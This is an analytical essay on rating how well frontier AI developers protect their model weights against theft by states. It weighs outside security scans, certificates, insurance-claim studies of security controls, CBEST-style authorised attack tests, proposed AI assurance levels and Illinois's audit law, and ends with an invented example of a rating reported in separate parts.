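The scores are rough and date from 2024. RAND describes them as a centre of mass of expert opinion, not as averages. The experts agreed fairly well about software flaws, credentials and access control, but disagreed much more about isolated networks, physical access, suppliers and the recruitment of insiders. Apart from suppliers, outsiders can observe almost nothing in these more disputed categories, so scans cannot help settle the disagreement.

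RAND's analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret. RAND warns that developers will find their weights much harder to protect if their own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. An outside scan for open ports would not detect a government order to hand over the weights. The security of training methods is even harder to judge from outside, because a researcher can carry them in their head. RAND's 2026 sequel lists 44 routes an attacker could use to obtain them.

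Good protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker needs only one complete path to the weights. Suppose each of the nine categories gave a state an independent 10 per cent chance of success. A state that tried all nine would have a 61 per cent chance of success. If the developer blocked one category completely, that chance would fall only to 57 per cent. An improvement that raised a company's rating from a D to an A could therefore make very little difference to a patient attacker.

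### How far a score should change an estimate

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Nobody knows the real ratio for cybersecurity ratings and state attacks, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 developers could withstand a state that made attacking them a priority. Suppose also that 95 per cent of those 20 have a clean score, as do 80 per cent of the other 80.

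| | Clean score | Poor score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could withstand a state | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Could not | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Without a score, the best estimate of the chance that a given developer could withstand a state is 20 per cent. A clean score raises that to about 23 per cent, because 19 of the 83 developers with clean scores could withstand a state. A poor score lowers it to about 6 per cent, because only one of the 17 with poor scores could.

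Calculating with odds gives the same result. A probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a clean score is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, and multiplying the odds by it gives 0.30, or a probability of 23 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a poor score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25, which reduces the odds to 0.0625 and the probability to 6 per cent. A clean score changes the estimate only slightly because its ratio is close to 1, the value that would leave the estimate unchanged.

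Clean scores are weak evidence that a developer could stop a state, because many developers that could not stop one also have clean scores. The 80 per cent figure is a guess, but a high number is plausible. Bitsight puts most of the organisations it rates in its top category, and a company with a professional security team should do better than average. RAND also suggests in its 2026 report that most frontier developers may already follow the industry's best practices, which correspond to RAND's lower security levels.

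Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | Clean among those that could withstand a state | Clean among the rest | Estimate before | After a clean score | After a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95% | 80% | 20% | 23% | 6% |
| Visible care is a better guide to internal care | 95% | 50% | 20% | 32% | 2% |
| Weak developers tidy up whatever raters check | 95% | 92% | 20% | 21% | 14% |
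| Strong developers neglect unimportant websites | 85% | 80% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Half of developers could withstand a state | 95% | 80% | 50% | 54% | 20% |
| Almost none could | 95% | 80% | 2% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

A poor score moves the estimate further than a clean one in every row, but not always by much. The fourth row covers the case where some well-defended developers keep their weights on an isolated network and neglect an old recruitment site, so a poor score lowers the estimate only from 20 to 16 per cent. Poor scores are strong evidence only if developers that could stop a state almost always score well. That is plausible, but nobody has checked it.

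The last row is probably the most realistic for SL5, since RAND judged in 2024 that this level was out of reach. If hardly any developer could withstand a top-priority operation, the estimated chance that a particular developer could do so stays close to zero even after a clean score.

Better scores for strong developers could not fix this. Even if all 20 in the original example had clean scores, a developer with a clean score would have only a 24 per cent chance of being able to withstand a state. A clean score would need a likelihood ratio of 36 to raise that chance from 20 to 90 per cent, so at most 2.6 per cent of the developers that could not withstand a state could have one, instead of 80 per cent. A rater that works only from outside could hardly be so selective, because it gives the same score to two companies that differ only in their internal defences.

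Asking more raters would not help much either. Even if three raters made fully independent errors, three clean scores would raise the estimate only from 20 to just under 30 per cent. In practice, raters scan many of the same servers and none can inspect the internal network, so a second rater's clean score adds little to the first. A year of clean scores from one rater also adds little.

### Why nobody can validate such a rating

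Real data could replace the invented percentages if researchers could compare developers' scores with the outcomes of state attacks. Part of the difficulty is that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, as Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A system with no known weakness may still have one that nobody has found, even after years without trouble. Herley mentions using a password of six lower-case characters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not show that the password was good.

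This asymmetry supports giving more weight to poor scores than to clean ones, whatever the exact percentages, because a confirmed flaw shows that a server has a weakness, while a clean scan shows only that the rater didn't find one.

Herley also shows that a claim of insecurity without a deadline cannot be refuted, because the attack may still come. A rater that gave a developer an F could defend the grade indefinitely. A testable rating must give a probability for a fixed period, and testing it requires many companies and a reliable list of those that were breached. Data on ordinary breaches partly meet both conditions. Marsh McLennan's study of Bitsight, for example, had almost 16,000 company-years and a list of insurance claims.

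There are few frontier developers and no reliable list of their breaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only limited reassurance, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that eight developers have operated for five years each, or 40 developer-years in total, and that nobody has detected a theft. If the true rate were 7.5 per cent a year for each developer, we would expect three thefts in that time, and the probability of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore 7.5 per cent, meaning that a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the record. If developers noticed only half of all thefts, the true rate would have to be twice as high to produce the same expected number of detected thefts, so the bound would rise to 15 per cent. If they noticed one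 theft in ten, the bound would be 75 per cent, and the record would rule out very little.

At 7.5 per cent a year, a developer would have a 31 per cent chance of losing its weights at least once in five years. At 15 per cent, the chance would be 53 per cent. All eight developers could therefore have no publicly known thefts even if about half of them had secretly lost their weights. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same for every developer and every year. States have more reason to steal as models become more valuable, so even an accurate record of past years could understate the risk in the next one.

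Testing a rating is harder than estimating an overall rate, because researchers would have to compare well-rated developers with badly rated ones. Suppose that well-rated developers have a 2 per cent risk of theft each year and badly rated ones 4 per cent. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level, a study would need about 1,100 developer-years in each group. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take about 250 years to provide enough data for both groups, even if somebody noticed every theft.

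Researchers could enlarge the sample by adding other companies that states spy on, such as defence contractors and chip makers. This is the most promising way to get a usable number of cases, but it does not solve the problem of undetected intrusions. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. The existing tests contain too few espionage cases to supply the missing evidence.

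*Guarantees in Security* (2024), a philosophical essay, argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. A counterexample to a good rating would be a state stealing the model weights of a highly rated developer. If the theft goes undetected, the rater never learns of the case and has no reason to change its formula.

State attackers also choose their victims differently from most criminals. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) calculates risk by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the harm it does, and describes estimating the first of these as an unsolved problem. A criminal who wants money can scan thousands of companies and rob the easiest, so visible weaknesses affect both the chance of an attack and its chance of success. A state that wants one developer's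 model weights has already chosen its target. It will look for the weakest route in, and if the public servers are well secured it will try another. A rating formula fitted to criminal breaches may therefore be wrong for this kind of attacker, and no amount of data on criminal breaches would reveal the error.

### The case for scanning anyway

There are still good reasons to think that scans are informative about defence against states. One is that visible carelessness may reflect carelessness inside. Edwards and colleagues found only weak correlations between different kinds of lapse, but RAND's security levels support the argument without any correlation, because they are cumulative. The SL1 benchmark already calls for moderately frequent software updates and checks that staff install them, and SL2 and SL3 require faster updating. A developer that leaves a critical flaw on its own servers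 for many months is failing one of the easiest requirements, so by definition it also misses the benchmarks for SL4 and SL5. An outsider can conclude this without knowing how the developer protects its model weights.

RAND offers its benchmarks as guidance and does not claim that they fit every company, so missing one does not always mean that a developer is exposed. A neglected marketing site with no connection to the weights could break the rule on updates without giving a state a way in. A rater would have to establish that the flawed system belongs to the developer and that it gives access to something important, and it usually cannot establish the access. With that caveat, evidence of carelessness counts against a developer's claim to have reached any of the five levels.

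A clean score can help show that a developer meets SL2, but no higher level, because SL3 adds the threat from insiders and a scan gives no information about them. Even for SL2 the support is partial, since that benchmark also requires encrypted weights, records of every sensitive use of them, and guarded data centres.

Intelligence agencies also have budgets and deadlines, and they have no reason to use a valuable secret flaw against a company they can break into by simpler means. Di Tizio and colleagues studied advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for skilled groups, many working on behalf of states, that pursue chosen targets. From more than 500 public reports, they compiled the campaigns of 86 such groups between 2008 and early 2020. Of 352 campaigns, 162 exploited at least one software flaw, and most of these relied on flaws that were already public.

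The researchers then simulated how organisations with different updating habits would have fared against the campaigns. They used the release dates of five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, to work out which version each organisation would have been running when each campaign struck. Compared with an organisation that installed each update at once, one that waited a month had 4.9 times the odds of compromise, and one that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds. Raters measure updating speed, among other things, so this is the best evidence that their measurements are relevant to defence against capable attackers.

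This evidence is of limited help to a rater because the five programs run on employees' computers, and a scan of public servers reveals little about those. Between 14 and 33 per cent of the attacks would have succeeded even against an organisation that updated immediately. Targeted phishing emails featured in 252 of the 352 campaigns, while attacks on public-facing applications and remote access services together featured in no more than 13. On those figures, a state would rarely have got in through the systems that raters scan.

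The balance has probably shifted since then. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that exploited flaws have overtaken misused credentials as the most common way in, and in Verizon's earlier figures most espionage breaches began with an exploited flaw. The change may be smaller than it looks, because Verizon and Di Tizio and colleagues may count differently. An email whose attachment exploits a flaw could be counted as an email attack or as an exploited flaw. But Di Tizio and colleagues' data end before large numbers of attackers began targeting VPNs and similar devices, which scans can find.

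The argument from economy is strongest for SL4, where attackers spread their people and money over many operations a year and so have reason to try the least expensive routes first. It also applies to the broad, untargeted state programmes that Anthropic says it can stop. It does not apply to SL5, where the attacker can spend a hundred times as much and has few other targets as important.

Even at SL4, the attacks that cost a state least may not use weaknesses that are easy to see from outside. RAND notes that a state which has already paid to find unknown flaws and build tools can reuse them at little extra cost. But each use risks revealing the flaw to defenders, who would then fix it everywhere. If a developer's public systems have no visible flaws, a state has to take this risk when it could otherwise have avoided it, but nobody outside the state's agencies knows how much that deters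 them.

Scans can help estimate the risk from unpublished flaws, because an outsider can count a developer's exposed services without knowing whether any of them is flawed. RAND treats shrinking the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit, as the main theme of SL3. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Suppose each service has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw known only to the attacker. A developer with three exposed services would then have a 0.3 per cent chance of offering the attacker a way in, while one with 300 would have a 26 per cent chance.

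An ordinary rating partly hides the number of exposed services because it adjusts for company size, so a large company with 300 of them can look normal. The adjustment is fair for judging how careful a company is, but each additional service gives a spy another possible way in. For judging defence against a state, the unadjusted count is therefore more useful than the grade, and a list of the services is better still. This matters for SL3 and part of SL4, at which RAND expects developers to reduce what attackers can reach until specialists can check nearly all of it by hand. The count covers only machines that the rater can link to the developer, which often excludes the rented machines that hold the model weights.

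Finally, scans are cheap and need nobody's permission. A rater can repeat them every few days and include developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Repeated scans also let an outsider compare a developer's current score with its earlier ones. If a rater always misses the same servers, the error affects every score in much the same way, so a change in the score is still meaningful. Choi and Johnson's comparison of each hospital with itself in other years supports this use.

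If a developer that normally replaces vulnerable software within five days begins to take 40, a customer or regulator would have good reason to ask why. An outsider could not tell whether half the security team had resigned or the company had just bought a badly run subsidiary. Such a decline is direct evidence about the everyday practices that belong to SL1 and SL2. At higher levels it is only a reason to ask questions, because a developer could stop vetting staff or guarding its server rooms without any change in its score.

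Repeated scans are better at showing such trends than at catching each opening in time. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI is speeding up attacks from months to hours. A rater that scans every ten days may well find a new flaw only after an intruder has used it.

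## Inspection and authorised attacks as a basis for a rating

Assessors need a company's cooperation to judge the internal defences that an outside scan misses. They have to go inside, read the company's records, question its staff and perhaps try to break in with its permission. This takes weeks or months, and the strength of the evidence varies widely.

### Certificates

The weakest such evidence is a certificate that a company meets a general security standard. Under SOC 2, an American scheme, an accounting firm reports on a company's security controls, either as they stood on one date or as they worked over several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks, and a certifying body checks that the company follows it. Either process can establish what a scan cannot, such as whether the company closes the accounts of employees who leave.

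However, the company chooses which parts of its business the auditor examines, and neither scheme tests whether the controls would stop a particular class of attacker. A developer could hold both certificates for the service it sells even if neither covered the machines that store its model weights.

### Controls and insurance claims

A closer review looks at individual controls, and Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* tries to establish which ones matter. It compares companies' answers to a long questionnaire with claims and notices to insurers from November 2020 to November 2021. According to Computer Weekly, the companies were American and Canadian customers who assessed themselves. For each control, Marsh McLennan divided the incident rate among companies without it by the rate among companies with it.

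The table shows seven of the ten controls with the highest ratios. The rates in the last two columns follow from the study's overall incident rate of 9.6 per cent, if all the figures describe the same group of companies.

| Control | Ratio | Companies that have it | Implied incident rate without it | Implied incident rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on systems ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% | 45% | 8% |
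| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% | 18% | 8% |
| A team that monitors alerts | 2.19 | 88% | 18% | 8% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 11% | 5% |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 16% | 9% |
| A target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% | 12% | 8% |

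The evidence is weaker than the "direct link" between controls and reduced risk that Marsh McLennan (2023) claimed when it announced the study. Hardening has by far the highest ratio, but only 4 per cent of companies lacked it, and the study does not give the number of companies. If there were 500, only 20 lacked hardening, and about nine of those had an incident. With so few cases, the true ratio could plausibly be between 3 and 8. Hardening also leaves most of the problem unsolved, because about 81 per cent of incidents would have happened at companies that had it.

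Each ratio also reflects other things that companies with that control do. Critical flaws are worse than high-severity ones, yet the target for fixing high-severity flaws has the higher ratio. Probably only very thorough companies try to fix the less serious flaws within a week, and their thoroughness protects them in other ways. Industry can also affect a ratio. Educational institutions had an incident rate of 18.8 per cent, and only 16 per cent of them managed administrator rights centrally, so part of the ratio of 2.92 may come from differences between educational institutions and other organisations.

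Multi-factor authentication had a surprisingly weak relation with incidents. Companies that required it for remote logins did slightly better than those that did not, with a ratio of 1.25. But companies that required it for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, meaning they had more incidents than those that did not. Companies that required it for both, and for sensitive data as well, had a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that partial use does not help much. Another possibility is that companies under frequent attack are more likely to protect their administrators. Woods and Böhme found the same reversal for software updates.

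A later update found a still smaller difference. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations which regularly rehearse their breach response were 13 per cent less likely to have a material incident.

These ratios are generally no larger than those for outside-in ratings, so internal information does not necessarily predict ordinary incidents better than a scan does. This may be partly because nobody checked the answers. A company that wants cheap insurance has a motive to answer yes, and "yes" can cover very different practices. A reviewer who inspected 50 randomly chosen machines could distinguish a company that enforces its settings everywhere from one that bought the tool and seldom uses it. At an AI developer, the reviewer could also list every account that can read the model weights and ask why each one needs that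 access.

### An authorised attack, step by step

Even a verified control may fail when someone attacks it. A threat-led penetration test is an authorised attack on live systems that imitates the methods of a named class of real attacker. Britain's financial regulators have used such tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST, described in the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The regulator usually chooses which bank or other financial firm to test, though a firm can also ask for a test.

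In the first phase, which takes about six weeks, the regulator names the services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The firm identifies the systems that run those services, and they both agree on what the attackers should try to do, such as copy or alter certain data. A small control group of senior staff manages the test. Nobody else at the firm may know about it, because the test also measures whether the defenders notice an attack. The firm hires two accredited outside companies, one to gather intelligence and one to attack.

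The intelligence company then spends about ten weeks studying the firm as an attacker would. It looks for exposed servers, leaked documents and details about employees, and avoids direct contact with the firm's systems where it can. This is close to what a rater does, but the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* says that the important services "typically do not have a large footprint on the public internet". The firm therefore gives the intelligence company an overview of the systems behind those services, along with its address ranges and details of recent incidents. The intelligence company uses all this, together with evidence about real attackers, to write attack scenarios. It must consider scenarios involving malicious employees and compromised suppliers.

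The attack phase lasts about 14 weeks. The testers try to reach the agreed targets on the firm's working systems and usually report to the control group and the regulator every week. The control group can halt the test if it threatens to disrupt a service. If the testers make slow progress, the group can help them reach the next stage of the attack, which is called a "leg up". Afterwards the testers assess how well the firm detected and responded to them, and estimate what they could have achieved with more time and resources.

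In the last phase the firm draws up a repair plan, and the regulator then follows the repairs for six to 12 months or longer. The whole test takes nine to 12 months on average and has no pass mark.

The leg up makes such tests relevant to state-level attackers. Testers may not have an unpublished flaw in the firm's VPN, but the control group can give them the access that such a flaw would provide. They can then find out whether the internal network would stop a state that had used such a flaw to get in. A test of an AI developer could start from a researcher's laptop or a cloud administrator's account and measure how long the testers took to reach the model weights.

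CBEST imitates real attackers only in part, because it leaves out physical attacks and its testers have to respect the law. The Bank of England notes that real attackers may spend months on preparation and avoid some of these constraints. RAND describes a standard state operation (SL4) as 100 people working for a year, far longer than a 14-week attack phase. A developer that held out for 14 weeks would have passed a hard test, but an easier one than an SL4 operation.

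### What the tests find at banks

The regulators keep individual results confidential and publish a yearly summary without names. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests. The attackers that testers imitated most often included state actors, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test.

The authorised attacks succeeded because of ordinary faults. Some firms had unpatched or inconsistently configured systems. Others stored passwords in spreadsheets or open file shares, gave administrators more access than they needed, or failed to separate development systems from those in daily use. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling, and some monitoring teams missed the attack in its early stages.

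The summary lists ten types of weakness. A rater could have noticed only part of two of them, namely unpatched machines on the public internet and sensitive details in job advertisements or on social media. The Bank of England does not report how many firms had each weakness or how often the testers reached their final target, so the summary does not show how a typical firm would fare.

American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that gaps in basic cybersecurity persist even at the world's most regulated institutions. British regulators had by then been running these tests for more than ten years. AI developers have faced no comparable tests, which is a reason to doubt any claim that they have dealt with the basics.

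The firms assessed themselves more favourably, scoring their use of threat intelligence above target in every area, although the intelligence companies could challenge the scores. The self-assessment covered only threat intelligence, so it does not contradict the test results, but it shows that a good self-assessment of one function is little evidence about the others.

### Assurance levels for AI developers

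No equivalent of CBEST exists for frontier developers, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed proposal for auditing them. Independent experts with access to confidential information would check developers' safety and security. The audits would cover four kinds of risk, one of which is information security, including sabotage and the theft of weights and research. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

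| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one AI system, written statements, some confidential documents and interviews | Possible, with early pilots completed |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Parts of the systems' internals, security documents, records of past incidents, staff in several departments | Expected by early to mid-2026, given investment |
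| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything needed to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They insist on auditing the whole company, because a developer may protect its public service well while leaving its training systems or stored weights exposed. They report that at least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

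An assurance level describes how well an auditor has checked a developer's claims, while RAND's security levels describe which attackers the developer can withstand. A customer might reasonably trust a claim to SL4 based on written statements (AAL-1) less than a competitor's claim to SL3 that had survived months of inspection (AAL-2).

Checking a claim to SL3 is difficult but possible in principle. Auditors could count the people who can copy the weights, examine every system that outsiders can reach, and ask testers to try to steal a dummy file using an ordinary employee's account. For SL4 they would also have to examine hardware, suppliers and buildings, many of which belong to cloud providers. For SL5 they could check a developer against the draft standard of Thiergart and colleagues, but that would show only that the listed measures were in place. RAND's experts disagreed about whether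 those measures would stop a top-priority state operation.

Little of this has happened so far. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users and concentrated on what the models could do. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights are public. Neither review examined how a developer protects secret weights. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded outside evaluators. These evaluators would help to judge how well a company protects its weights only if they could examine where the weights are stored and who can read them, as well as how the models behave.

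### The audit duty in Illinois

One American state, Illinois, has made audits compulsory. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to companies that train very large models and have, with their affiliates, more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. California and New York also regulate such companies, but neither state requires independent audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

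The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. An independent auditor checks every year whether the developer has complied and assesses its internal controls. The auditor can see the unredacted documents and must describe its methods in the report.

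The law does not set a level of security. A developer could pass by promising and providing protection against amateurs, while one that aimed to stop attacks by a state and fell slightly short would have to explain the deviation. The auditor must have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models, but the law does not mention network security experts. The framework's security provision also covers only model weights, so a developer need not describe how it protects its training methods.

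The penalties are modest. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at one million dollars for a first violation and three million for each later one. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

### Whether inspectors are independent and well informed

The company under inspection usually pays the inspector, who may hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors failed to prevent major accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. There are so few frontier developers that a specialised auditor could hardly avoid such dependence. Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, as well as payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose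 rules against shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that supervises the auditors.

CBEST relies more on the regulator. The firm pays the testers, but the regulator monitors the test, and testers must report a firm that tips off its defenders, excludes vulnerable systems or presses for a favourable report. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testers between tests and asks for reasons if they do not.

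Inspectors also need to know which threats to test against. The intelligence companies in CBEST study real attackers, but they have limited time and may use only legal methods. Governments know more, and Britain's NCSC, for example, offers organisations warnings from what the Bank of England calls "privileged feeds", unavailable elsewhere. A state's plans to steal from an AI developer would be at least as secret. An intelligence agency could brief testers who have security clearance, but the public might then not learn what they tested or why. Giving testers some access at the start avoids part of this problem, because a developer can assume that a state will get in somehow and test what happens next.

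An inspection can help a thief, because the inspectors learn where the weights are and which defences are weak. An audit firm with several developers as clients would be an attractive target. CBEST firms use code names in their documents and remove server names, addresses and other technical details before sending reports to the regulator. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises, and lets them restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for anyone else to check the inspector's conclusions. An AI developer could reduce the danger further by asking testers to retrieve a dummy file from the store that holds the weights.

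### Validation without a record of thefts

Inspection-based ratings, like outside scores, cannot be validated against state attacks because too little data exists. Nobody can show that developers with good audits lose their weights less often. The Illinois law will not supply this data. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a state copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would have nothing to report under that provision.

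An attack test nevertheless supplies some evidence of its own, because it shows whether the testers can reach the weights. If they can, a better-funded attacker probably could too. A good result means more when the testers are strong. Suppose again that 20 of 100 developers could withstand a state, and that 19 of those 20 keep the testers out. If the testers are strong, perhaps only 24 of the other 80 also keep them out. A good result then raises the estimated chance that a developer could withstand a state from 20 to 44 per cent. If the testers are weak and 64 of the 80 keep them out, a good result raises that estimate no more than a clean outside scan does.

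### A rating in separate parts

A credible rating of an AI developer would therefore report each kind of evidence separately, with its date and the confidence it deserves. For an invented developer in December 2026, it might look like this:

| Part | Result | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scan | 14 exposed services, none with a known flaw; typical repair within six days | 1 December 2026 | High for the machines found, none for rented ones |
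| Verified controls: model weights | All SL2 measures in place, and seven of the ten SL3 measures checked | June 2026 | Moderate, based on documents, interviews and sampled records |
| Verified controls: training methods | SL1 measures in place | June 2026 | Low, based on interviews |
| Attack test | From an employee's laptop, testers reached the weights in five weeks, and nobody noticed for three | March 2026 | High for this route, none for bribery or break-ins |

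Averaging these results would hide the most important one, which is that the testers reached the weights. The dates also matter, because the developer may have closed the testers' route since March, though only a new test would show whether the repair works. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. If this developer moved its weights to another cloud provider, the results for the weights and the attack test would lapse at once, but the scan would still be valid.

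Publishing the attack result would give a developer more reason to keep its weakest systems out of the test, a problem CBEST avoids by keeping results confidential. The rater would therefore have to state what the testers were allowed to attack, and the regulator, rather than the developer, should make the final decision on that. The rater could also delay publication until the developer had repaired the faults, and leave out the route the testers took.

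The outside scan is a modest but useful part of such a rating. It can give attack testers a list of openings to start from and reveal machines the developer forgot to tell its auditors about. It also keeps the rating current between inspections, since a rater that scans every ten days would complete 27 to 36 scans in the time one CBEST test usually takes. Slower repairs or a sudden rise in exposed services could prompt an early inspection. If a developer refuses to admit inspectors, the rater can still publish the scan and leave the other rows blank.
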